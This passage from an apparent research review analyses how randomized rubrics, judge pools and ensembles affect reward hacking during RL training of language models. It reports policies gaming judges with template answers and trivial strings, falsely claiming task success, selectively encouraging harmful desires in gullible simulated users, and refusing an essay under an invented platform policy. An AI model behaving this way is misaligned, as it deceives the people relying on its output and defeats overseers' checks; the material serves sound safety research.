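The reverse happens if two judges give the exploit 0.6 and the honest answer 0.5, while the third gives the exploit 0 and the honest answer 0.9. The honest answer now has the higher mean score, 0.63 against 0.40, but the exploit wins two comparisons in three. Comparisons limit the influence of any single judge, whether that judge has a severe flaw or strongly objects to a problem the others missed.

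### Why dropping criteria might slow some exploits

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, drops random criteria from the rubric at each training step, so training maximizes an answer's average score over all the smaller rubrics this can produce. If every criterion has the same weight and the method always keeps the same number of them, that average equals the answer's score on the full rubric. Rubric Dropout still improved the scores that a stronger judge gave in their experiments, so the improvement needs another explanation.

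Their analysis starts with how the score is scaled. Dropping criteria lowers the total weight an answer can earn, so a program might divide the score by the remaining weight, by the original weight or by nothing. The choice doesn't matter in GRPO if the whole group shares the same remaining criteria, because dividing every score by the same number changes the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the number cancels. The same cancellation raised the exploit's 0.25 to an advantage of 2.65.

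The rest of the analysis looks at the advantage before the division. Let *w<sub>k</sub>* be the weight of criterion *k*, and let δ<sub>*k*</sub> be the difference between an answer's result on that criterion (1 or 0) and the group's average result. With the full rubric, the answer's advantage before scaling is *u* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*δ<sub>*k*</sub>. If the program independently drops each criterion with probability *f*, each term stays with probability 1 − *f*, and the mean and variance become:

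mean = (1 − *f*)*u*

variance = *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup>δ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>2</sup>

Dropout shrinks every answer's mean by the same factor, so it doesn't favor any answer on average, but the variance differs between answers. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 on each of six criteria. Both have *u* = 6. With *f* at one half, both have a mean of 3, but the first gets either 6 or 0, a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

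Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows learning most in the directions where it is largest. An exploit that depends on one criterion would spread more slowly than an improvement that satisfies many. They call this a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism. The variance is highest when *f* is one half, and their best results on medical questions came at about that rate. They don't treat this as confirmation, because dropping more criteria also leaves less of the rubric to define a good answer, and their tests can't separate the two effects.

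The variance also doesn't distinguish exploits from honest answers. An honest answer that stands out only because it gives the correct drug dose depends on one criterion, so it gets the same noisy signal as an exploit that depends on one. A template with headers, a summary and a polite closing might satisfy ten generic criteria at once and get a steady signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation suggests a more direct explanation, which the variance formula leaves out. Suppose one answer in a group of eight meets a criterion that the others miss, and the eight are otherwise equal. With the full rubric, its advantage is 2.65. If dropout removes that criterion half the time, the answers tie in those cases and the group has no effect, so the answer's mean advantage falls to 1.32. If the answer instead leads on six criteria, dropout removes all six only one time in 64. Whenever any of them remains,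 the division restores the advantage to 2.65, so the mean is 2.60. On prompts where little else separates the answers, dropout therefore halves the average reward for meeting a single criterion but hardly changes it for a broad improvement.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If three criteria require the same thing in different words, independent dropout removes all of them only one time in eight, and an exploit that satisfies them still has a mean advantage of 2.32. Yang and colleagues therefore propose Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. Dropping the three together half the time would bring the mean advantage back to 1.32.

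### How long noise can hide an exploit

If random judges only make the scores noisier, the policy may need more samples to tell an exploit from honest work. The error in an average of *n* independent scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of scores halves it.

Suppose judges accept an exploit 25 percent of the time and honest work 20 percent of the time. After 100 pass-or-fail scores for each, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, larger than the true difference of 5. After 10,000 scores for each, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so the exploit's higher acceptance rate is obvious. A training run that scores 1,000 answers per step produces those 20,000 scores in 20 steps.

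These averages affect the model through many small updates, without the training program storing them. Because each update changes the model's parameters only slightly, random pushes in different directions largely cancel, while a small push in a consistent direction adds up. After *n* updates of similar size, the consistent part has grown in proportion to *n* and the random part in proportion to √*n*.

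Noise can still protect something from repeated questions if the number of revealing answers is limited. The best-known example is a holdout set, data that an analyst sets aside to check whether a pattern in the training data is real. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how this check fails when the analyst keeps reusing the holdout set and lets each result guide the next question.

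In one experiment, the training set and the holdout set each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes. The labels were also random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. The analyst selected the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier appeared to be over 63 percent accurate on both sets.

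Their remedy, called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each quantity the analyst asks about, it follows these steps:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, return the training average, which the analyst already has.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout average with random noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
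4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

With this procedure, the same analyst got estimates close to the true 50 percent. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that count against the budget grows more slowly than *n*<sup>2</sup>. Answering every question accurately is harder. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do this for more than about *n*<sup>2</sup> questions if each can depend on earlier answers and the questioner knows the true distribution of the data.

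A judge used in training lacks most of the features that make Thresholdout work. It must score every answer, often hundreds of thousands of times, and can't stop when a budget runs out, as Thresholdout does. Most of Thresholdout's replies also reveal nothing new, whereas every score from a random judge reveals some information about the pool's average.

The two methods also protect different things. Thresholdout keeps the analyst from learning the quirks of one sample, so its answers stay close to the population average. If a designer treats four judges as a sample from all possible judges, a similar mechanism might keep the policy from fitting the quirks of those four. It would not remove a flaw that most possible judges share, because that flaw is part of the population average.

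### When the policy can infer the draw

So far, the policy has had no way of knowing which judge will score its answer. If it can infer the judge, it no longer has to settle for an exploit of the average. The best expected score without that information is the first of these expressions, and the best score with it is the second:

max<sub>*y*</sub> E<sub>*j*</sub>[S<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*)] ≤ E<sub>*j*</sub>[max<sub>*y*</sub> S<sub>*j*</sub>(*y*)]

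Suppose each of four judges accepts a different exploit that the other three reject. A policy that can't identify the judge earns 0.25 on average from any one exploit, less than the 0.30 it would earn from honest work that succeeds 30 percent of the time. If it can identify the judge, it earns 1 by choosing the matching exploit. Even a clue that identifies the judge correctly only 40 percent of the time is enough to make exploits more rewarding than honest work, since following it earns 0.40 on average.

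Williams and colleagues show that a language model can learn this kind of targeting from a small minority of raters. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model saw a short description of each user, and the descriptions of users who rewarded encouragement suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot.

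Even when only 2 percent of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. This also happened when the groups differed in ways other than descriptions that called the users gullible. The small share gave no protection because the model could treat these users as a separate case, in which encouragement reliably earned a thumbs-up. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

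Judges could reveal themselves in similar ways. If the policy's prompt includes the rubric, the policy can see which criteria count and doesn't have to infer them. If a developer assigns one judge to medical questions and another to programming, the subject of the question identifies the judge, and the policy effectively trains against a fixed judge in each field. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who talk with the model also reveal information about themselves. A judge that comments on a draft before scoring the final answer would do the same.

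A fixed random seed can also help the policy identify its judge. Yang and colleagues choose which criteria to drop using a seed computed from the prompt's identifier and the training step number, so a prompt that returns later gets a new selection. If they had used only the identifier, each prompt would have kept the same criteria for the whole run, and a policy that saw the prompt many times could have learned to satisfy only those. A designer can check for such leaks by training a simple classifier to predict the judge from everything the policy sees. If the classifier does better than chance, the policy may be able to as well.

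## What have training experiments with random rubrics, prompts and judges found?

The most thorough test so far is of Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout, which leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. Two other papers picked reward models at random, but only as a baseline for their own methods.

### A changing rubric and two judges

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GRPO with sixteen answers per prompt. Some runs used medical prompts and others science prompts. The rubrics averaged about 30 criteria for medicine and 27 for science. GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, was the training judge.

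Every 20 steps, the policy also answered questions from a separate benchmark. The medical benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The science benchmark was a set of 368 ResearchQA questions that don't appear in the training data. Both the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers. The gold judge costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge and had no influence on training.

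Without dropout, the 8B medical model's scores from both judges rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. The gold score then fell while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 percent. A constant bias in the gold judge couldn't produce this pattern, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

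In the dropout runs, the program ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each step, but always kept at least three. The judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so dropout required no extra calls. These are the average gold scores from steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
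| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

A developer who relied on the training judge would hardly have noticed the difference dropout made. At step 600, that judge accepted between 87 and 90 percent of the benchmark criteria in every 8B run. But on science, the gold judge accepted 46.0 percent without dropout and 53.4 percent with half the criteria dropped.

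The gains were largest on criteria about substance. For the 8B science model, the share of criteria that the gold judge accepted rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent for comparing ideas or methods, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent for giving examples. On medicine, the share rose from 31.3 to 44.0 percent for taking the patient's context into account and hardly changed for communication. One would expect this pattern if dropout discouraged templates. But at the same dropout rate, the 4B medical model showed almost no gain on context, although its overall score rose.

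### How much to drop, and what to drop together

Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates, from 20 to 60 percent, on the 8B medical model. In order of increasing dropout, the late gold scores were 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7 percent, compared with 28.2 percent without dropout. The score at 60 percent dropout was lower than the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. The dip at 40 percent dropout suggests that differences of about a point may be due to chance.

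They also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. It scored 27.0, lower than any dropout rate and lower than the ordinary rubric. The training judge also gave the POW3R model the most undeserved credit, accepting 42.2 percent of criteria that the gold judge rejected, compared with 40.4 percent for the ordinary rubric. This may be because the answers differ most on criteria the policy is just learning to game. The test used a simplified version of POW3R that didn't smooth the weights over time or balance them across categories, so the original might do better.

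Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, their version of dropout that drops similarly worded criteria together. For example, one training rubric, about a childhood elbow injury, has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes after age five. In the paper's main comparison, Block Dropout beat independent dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across both subjects and all three model sizes.

At the same nominal rate of 50 percent, dropping whole groups removes about 30 percent of the variation in reward between answers, while independent dropout removes about 20 percent. The advantage of dropping groups might therefore come from stronger dropout, though Yang and colleagues say that this isn't the whole explanation. Their tests of different rates offer some support, since independently dropping 60 percent of the medical criteria lowered the score.

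### Would stopping early do as well?

Dropout had little effect on the highest gold score that any checkpoint (a saved version of the model) reached. For the 8B medical model, the peak was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak.

With 50 percent dropout, the 8B science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, ten points above the average late in the dropout run. That peak is probably somewhat overstated because it was chosen from about thirty noisy evaluations, but not by ten points.

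Finding the point where quality peaks takes a gold judge, because the training judge's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Using a gold judge would have been affordable in this setup. In the science runs, the training judge scored about 1,000 answers per step, or 20,000 between evaluations. Grading 368 benchmark answers at 20 times the price costs about as much as 7,400 calls to the training judge, if the texts are similar in length. Dropout would be more valuable on tasks without a trustworthy gold judge, since it limits the damage from training too long. It can also be combined with early stopping. On science, the best checkpoint with 50 percent dropout was 2.3 points better than the best without it at 8B, but only 0.2 points better at 4B.

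Dropout might also just slow training down, so that the policy reaches the same bad state later. To check this, Yang and colleagues compared 8B runs at points where the training judge was giving the same share of undeserved credit. When that share was 40 percent on medicine, the gold score was 28.5 without dropout and 31.3 with it. At 35 percent on science, the score was 50.8 without dropout and 52.5 with it. The gap also persisted when they extended the runs to two passes through the training data. Both results suggest that dropout does more than delay the decline, though each comes from a single run per condition.

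### One run per setting

Training runs with different random seeds can produce different scores, and Yang and colleagues repeated only one of their settings, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the only run without dropout scored 23.2. The paper's headline gain of up to 3 percent on HealthBench-Hard comes from the better run.

Block Dropout also had two runs in this setting, which scored 25.1 and 25.9. It scored 1.1 points below independent dropout in the earlier pair of runs and 2.8 points above it in the later pair. The main results table uses the earlier independent run, which gives independent dropout its larger gain, while the comparison with Block Dropout uses the later one, which gives Block Dropout its larger gain.

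The pattern across settings is more convincing than any single comparison. In five of the six combinations of model size and subject, the run without dropout scored below both dropout runs. If dropout made no difference, the chance of this happening in at least five of the six would be about 2 percent. Replacing the 26.2 with the 23.1 reduces the count to four, and the chance of at least four is about 10 percent.

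The science results are the strongest evidence. All six dropout runs beat their baselines there, and the 7-point gain at 8B is more than twice the gap between the repeated medical runs. But no science runs were repeated, so it's unknown how much those scores vary. They might vary more than the medical scores, because science scores fall so steeply that a decline starting 50 steps earlier or later would noticeably change the late average.

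### Was it the redrawing?

The 600 steps cover only about 1.3 passes through the training data, so most prompts appear just once, and none gets a second selection of criteria until about step 460. Until then, redrawing the criteria at every step, which is meant to keep the policy from training against a fixed target, is equivalent to permanently deleting a random half of each rubric before training begins. The gold scores peaked and the runs began to separate during this first pass.

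During the first pass, a generic criterion such as "well-organized" counts on some prompts and not others, so a template written to satisfy it earns credit only on those prompts. Permanently removing some criteria from each prompt's rubric would have the same effect and give the judge less to read. The experiments don't include a run with rubrics shortened this way, so they can't show whether redrawing the criteria matters in the second pass.

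The experiments also include no run with a complete rubric and equally noisy scores. According to the variance argument, dropout helps because its noise falls most heavily on answers that depend on one criterion, but ordinary noise might have helped as well. Over steps 300 to 600 on science, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.347 with 50 percent dropout and 0.295 without. Noisy rewards could preserve variety by making the policy slower to settle on one template. A lower learning rate, which the paper doesn't test, might do the same.

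### Reward models drawn at random

The two papers that drew reward models at random did so to test methods that learn which reward model to use. In both, a reward model picked the better of two answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the policy to make that answer more likely relative to the other.

In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters each. Their random baseline picked one at random for each batch of sixteen prompts. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) trained another Llama model with four smaller reward models and picked one at random for each pair of answers. The table shows *LASeR*'s average accuracy on three sets of reasoning questions and the other paper's results on three of its five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice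 questions on many subjects, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to those it gave before DPO. All figures are percentages.

| How the program chose the preferred answer | Nguyen and colleagues, average | *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model throughout, average of the four | 73.6 | 73.9 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
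| One reward model throughout, best of the four | 75.1 | 74.5 | 57.0 | 61.9 |
| Random draw | 74.7 | 73.5 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| All four, by mean score or majority vote | 73.7 | 74.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Learned selection | 76.3 | 75.7 | 57.4 | 63.2 |

The random draw did better than combining all four reward models in *LASeR* and worse in the other paper. *LASeR*'s comparison is hard to interpret because the random run took longer to converge, so it trained for 25 iterations while the runs with a single reward model or a combination trained for 10. Averaging was also a weak baseline because the four reward models score on different scales, so whichever has the widest range can dominate the mean. A version that instead kept the pairs on which the reward models agreed most scored 75.4, above the random draw.

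*LASeR* also tests the methods on everyday chat requests, where the random draw seems to have done worse than averaging. The learned method won 78 percent of comparisons against the model trained with random draws and 73 percent against the one trained with averaged scores. The paper doesn't compare the random-draw and averaged-score models directly.

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, choosing one of four reward models at random did worse than taking their majority vote on all five benchmarks. Label accuracy may explain the difference. On human-labeled pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly, the random choice agreed with the human label 79.8 percent of the time, about the same as the average model in the pool. The majority vote agreed 83.2 percent of the time, because voting cancels some individual errors.

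The random draw also scored below the average of the four single-model runs on every benchmark, which label accuracy doesn't explain. Reward models with different preferences may have pushed the policy in conflicting directions, but the gaps are small and the paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs.

Neither paper tracks whether the reward model's score diverges from true quality during training, so these results don't show whether random draws reduce reward hacking. Both papers also use DPO. In GRPO, drawing and averaging differ because of the division by the standard deviation, and DPO has no equivalent step.

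A limited search found no training experiment, with AgentTune or any other system, that compares random judge prompts with a fixed one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests ensembles of judges or prompts for future work. It found that policies trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write adversarial answers, which also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark judged by a language model. Choosing randomly among judges would have helped only if some of the judges rejected those answers.

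### What combining reward models achieved

Researchers had already tried to reduce reward hacking by combining several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model as a substitute for true human preferences. In some experiments, they mislabeled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

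They tested three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In one set of experiments, they generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. With mislabeled data, the mean eventually favored worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but the other two rules did not.

When Coste and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model eliminated it. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times larger, which significantly reduced performance.

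Drawing one judge at random can't reproduce the effect of taking the lowest score. If one of four judges accepts an exploit and the other three reject it, the lowest score is 0, but the mean score and the expected score from a random draw are both 0.25. Random drawing therefore resembles taking the mean, the weakest of the three rules.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because all the members make similar errors. Using different model families doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on the average verdict of four evaluators: the Qwen model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept getting more favorable.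 Drawing one of these evaluators at random would reward much the same behavior on average, so it would probably fail in a similar way, though perhaps later.

### A comparison that would isolate randomness

An experiment to measure the effect of randomness would need to separate it from the effects of judge variety and ordinary noise. It could use four judges with different known biases, built like those in the CHERRL environment, which add a bonus whenever an answer has a chosen feature. Researchers could then count exploits directly and measure quality with a gold judge outside the pool. Five kinds of run would cover the main possibilities.

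| Source of the score | Judge calls per answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge, with separate runs for each of the four | 1 | Measures hacking without variety or added noise |
| One fixed judge plus matched noise | 1 | Tests whether noise alone slows hacking |
| Mean of all four judges | 4 | Measures the benefit of variety without a draw |
| One judge drawn per group | 1 | Adds randomness while keeping answers comparable |
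| One judge drawn per answer | 1 | Shows the effect of mixing judges within a group |

The matched noise should vary as much as the scores do when the judge changes, but be unrelated to the answer it is added to. One way to create it is to record how far a randomly drawn judge's scores differ from the pool's mean on one group of answers, then add those differences to a fixed judge's scores for an unrelated group. If this noise reduced hacking as much as drawing judges did, the variety of judges would explain little of the reduction.

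The researchers should run the experiment both with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without it, drawing and averaging give the same expected update, so a consistent difference between them would mean that the noise itself matters.

The comparison with averaging also has to account for the number of judge calls. With 4,000 calls per step, averaging four judges can score 1,000 answers, while drawing one judge for each group can score 4,000. A fair test would compare the methods once with equal numbers of answers and once with equal numbers of calls. A version for rubrics would draw criteria instead of judges, add a run with some criteria permanently removed, and continue for several passes through the data.

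The two pairs of repeated medical runs imply a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between identical runs, though an estimate from four runs is very uncertain. With that much variation, an experiment would need about ten seeds for each kind of run to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gain like the one on medicine at 8B. Two or three seeds might be enough for a 7-point gain like the one on science.

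## Which judges belong in the pool, and when is asking all of them better than drawing one?

Drawing one judge at random gives little or no protection against a flaw that all or most judges in the pool share. A designer choosing a pool therefore needs to know both how accurate each judge is and how often the judges make the same mistakes.

### How often judges are wrong together

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 judges on recordings of AI agents using computers. Each recording contains the agent's screenshots, actions and written reasoning, and the judge decides whether the agent completed its task. Human annotators determined the correct verdict for 1,019 recordings. The agent failed in 57 percent of them.

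The study measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Among the top judges, κ was about 0.71. Most of this agreement comes from judges being right together, so κ doesn't directly show how often they are wrong together. Suppose two judges each accept half of the recordings and are each wrong on 10 percent. With a κ of 0.71, they agree on 85.5 percent of recordings. Each is wrong alone on 7.25 percent, and both are wrong on 2.75 percent, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

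This overlap makes voting much less useful. Three judges with independent errors and 90 percent accuracy would reach 97 percent by majority vote. Sun and colleagues found that the best single judge was right 89.7 percent of the time, and that a vote among three top judges added only about a point. Choosing judges from different companies would hardly have helped, since κ averaged 0.731 within model families and 0.709 across them.

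On 99 percent of the recordings, at least one judge gave the correct verdict. This is weak evidence of a diverse pool, because a judge that accepts everything and one that rejects everything would together score 100 percent on this measure. One judge in the study accepted 99.8 percent of the successful recordings, and another rejected 92.2 percent of the failed ones. At least one of those two would be correct on at least 95 percent of all recordings, but drawing between them at random wouldn't reliably pick the correct one.

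Judges also wrongly accepted failed recordings about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones, and every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. Judges rely heavily on what the agent writes about its own progress, so a failed run that ends with a claim of success often passes, and a policy can easily learn to write such claims.

On 284 especially difficult recordings, the judge with the best overall accuracy wrongly accepted 30 percent of the failures. A judge drawn at random from all 27 would have accepted 59 percent on average. Adding judges therefore doesn't make the pool safer if they are more lenient than those already in it.

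### Exploits that fool other judges

Those recordings show ordinary failures by agents not trained to fool the judges. Training can produce more deliberate exploits, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether these also work on judges the policy never trained against. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to match the scores of a gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score the results.

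| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Did its exploits fool the gold judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model that scores directly | 87.8 | No |
| 4B model that reasons first, trained only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | No |
| 4B model that reasons first, taught to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |

All three judges eventually gave their policies nearly the highest possible score. A designer could not have predicted which exploits would carry over from the agreement figures, which come from ordinary answers. Carryover depended on how the judge had learned. The judge that imitated the gold judge's reasoning apparently picked up the gold judge's weaknesses as well.

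In the exploit that carried over, a trained Llama-3.1-8B model was asked for an essay on good habits and refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, praised its own refusal and invented the text of the policy. GPT-4.1 preferred answers like this to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of comparisons on a creative-writing test. Trained versions of two other models did less well on that test. Both stronger judges that were fooled come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether a strong judge from another company would have rejected these answers.

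A designer should therefore find out how each judge was trained. A small judge that learned from a larger one's explanations may add little variety to a pool that already contains the larger one. The judges that Sun and colleagues trained may be an example, because their training data favored explanations written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Auditing the judges before training

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* compares judges more directly. It tests each judge on 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 math problems and records how often the judge accepts each kind. It also measures how often the starting policy produces each kind. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per training step gives an exploit's exposure, which is the number of times per step that training would initially reward it.

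The original policy used the exploits too rarely to learn them, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. They then did 36 main training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. The policy learned an exploit in 12 runs, and the first one it learned was always the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the exploits by the judge's false-positive rate alone would have identified the first one in only 6 of those runs. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

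All of this happened on hard problems. On easy ones, exploits stayed rare even at exposures as high as 9.4. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

The audit found very large differences between judges. These are the shares of problems on which each of six judges accepted a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:".

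| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

The last two judges in the table come from the same developer and the same year, but one accepts "{" on most problems and the other never does. The largest judge, which is also one of the newest, is the most vulnerable to that string. Each candidate therefore needs to be tested, because its size, age and developer don't reliably show whether it is vulnerable.

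### What the audit implies for a random pool

Every run in the study used a single judge, so applying its results to a random pool is an untested extrapolation. A pool that draws with equal odds from the first three judges in the table would accept "{" on about 25 percent of problems. That is better than the worst judge but worse than the other two, so a designer who knew these figures would use xVerify alone.

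Randomization is therefore insurance for designers who can't tell which judge is best, and ordinary accuracy tests don't always identify it. R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the second judge in the table, classifies ordinary answers more accurately than the original (97.9 percent against 93.3). But on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

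How well the insurance works depends on how often the policy initially produces the exploit. In the main runs, the policy never learned an exploit whose exposure was below 1.92. With 256 answers per step, the exposures for "{" would be as follows.

| Share of answers that are "{" at the start | R1-Distill-Verifier | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | xVerify | Random draw from the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
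| 2% | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.04 | 2.6 |

The alternative of picking one of the three judges blindly and keeping it for the whole run carries a one-in-three chance of picking the vulnerable judge. At a starting share of 2 percent, drawing a new judge for each group keeps the exposure below 1.92 and probably prevents the exploit from taking hold within 300 steps. At 4 percent, the same method pushes the exposure above 1.92, and the study's timing formula would predict exploitation at about step 105, compared with step 40 for R1-Distill-Verifier alone. Redrawing would then replace a one-in-three risk of failure with a likely but slower failure.

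Exposure may overstate the danger, because GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average. If the judges accept 20 percent of the policy's other answers to hard problems, the acceptance rate for "{" is 43 percentage points higher than that with R1-Distill-Verifier but only about 5 points higher with the pool. A gap that small may not be enough for an exploit to spread. In one of the study's additional runs, the judge accepted a fake system message on 30 percent of problems and the starting policy's answers on 26 percent, and the fake message never spread, although it had the highest exposure.

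The pool also changes which exploit is the most dangerous. R1-Distill-Verifier alone accepts "{" slightly more often than "Thought process:". A judge drawn at random from the pool accepts "Thought process:" on about 33 percent of problems and "{" on 25 percent, because two of the three judges often accept "Thought process:" and only one often accepts "{". If the policy produces both equally often, it would probably learn "Thought process:" first.

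This tendency could grow stronger as training continues. In six runs, a second exploit appeared after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often. Once an exploit fills most of a group, another can gain on it only by earning rewards more reliably. With a random pool, that would mean fooling more of the judges.

An audit covers only known exploits, and it may also miss problems that appear only in training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether two correct math solutions use different approaches. It matched human labels 85 percent of the time, while human annotators agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. But when the researchers used a language-model judge's diversity score as a reward, the policy learned to satisfy the judge's preferences without finding more approaches.

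### Can several prompts stand in for several judges?

Rewording a judge's prompt is easier than adding another model to the pool, and AgentTune's rotation relies on rewording. Changing a prompt can have a large effect, as Zhao and colleagues found when they removed the question from a judge's prompt.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found another large effect. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions using different judges, then tested the resulting models on 1,000 questions from HealthBench. The model trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge scored 0.310 when the judge rated each answer separately and 0.172 when it compared answers in pairs. For GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, the same change moved the score by less than 0.02. These results show that a prompt can make a judge much worse, but a judge with a worse prompt doesn't necessarily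 have different weaknesses.

The results for the fake-policy exploit are less encouraging. The researchers who found it changed the format, content and structure of the gold judge's prompt and added rules against the exploit, but the judge still accepted the answers. Drawing at random among those prompts would have given almost no protection, because the flaw was in the model.

Two prompts are useful together only if their verdicts differ more often than verdicts from repeated runs of one prompt, and if each prompt leads the judge to reject exploits that it accepts under the other. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on the same input at a temperature of 0.7, 6 to 9 percent of verdicts changed. Showing the judges a different selection of screenshots changed 5 to 7 percent, no more than rerunning them did. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7 percent but lowered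 accuracy by 7.2 points on average.

### A bias that does cancel

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it reads them can affect its verdict. Randomizing the order almost completely removes this position bias, which *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known reliability problems of language-model judges.

Suppose an answer should win 60 percent of its comparisons, and the judge adds 15 percentage points to whichever answer comes first. The answer wins 75 percent of the time in the first position and 45 percent in the second. If a coin flip decides the order, it wins 60 percent on average. The policy can't exploit the bias because its output doesn't affect the coin flip.

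The cancellation works because the two possible draws have equal and opposite biases. A pool of different judges lacks this symmetry. If most of them give higher scores to responses with headers, or most accept unfinished tasks, the average bias still favors the exploit.

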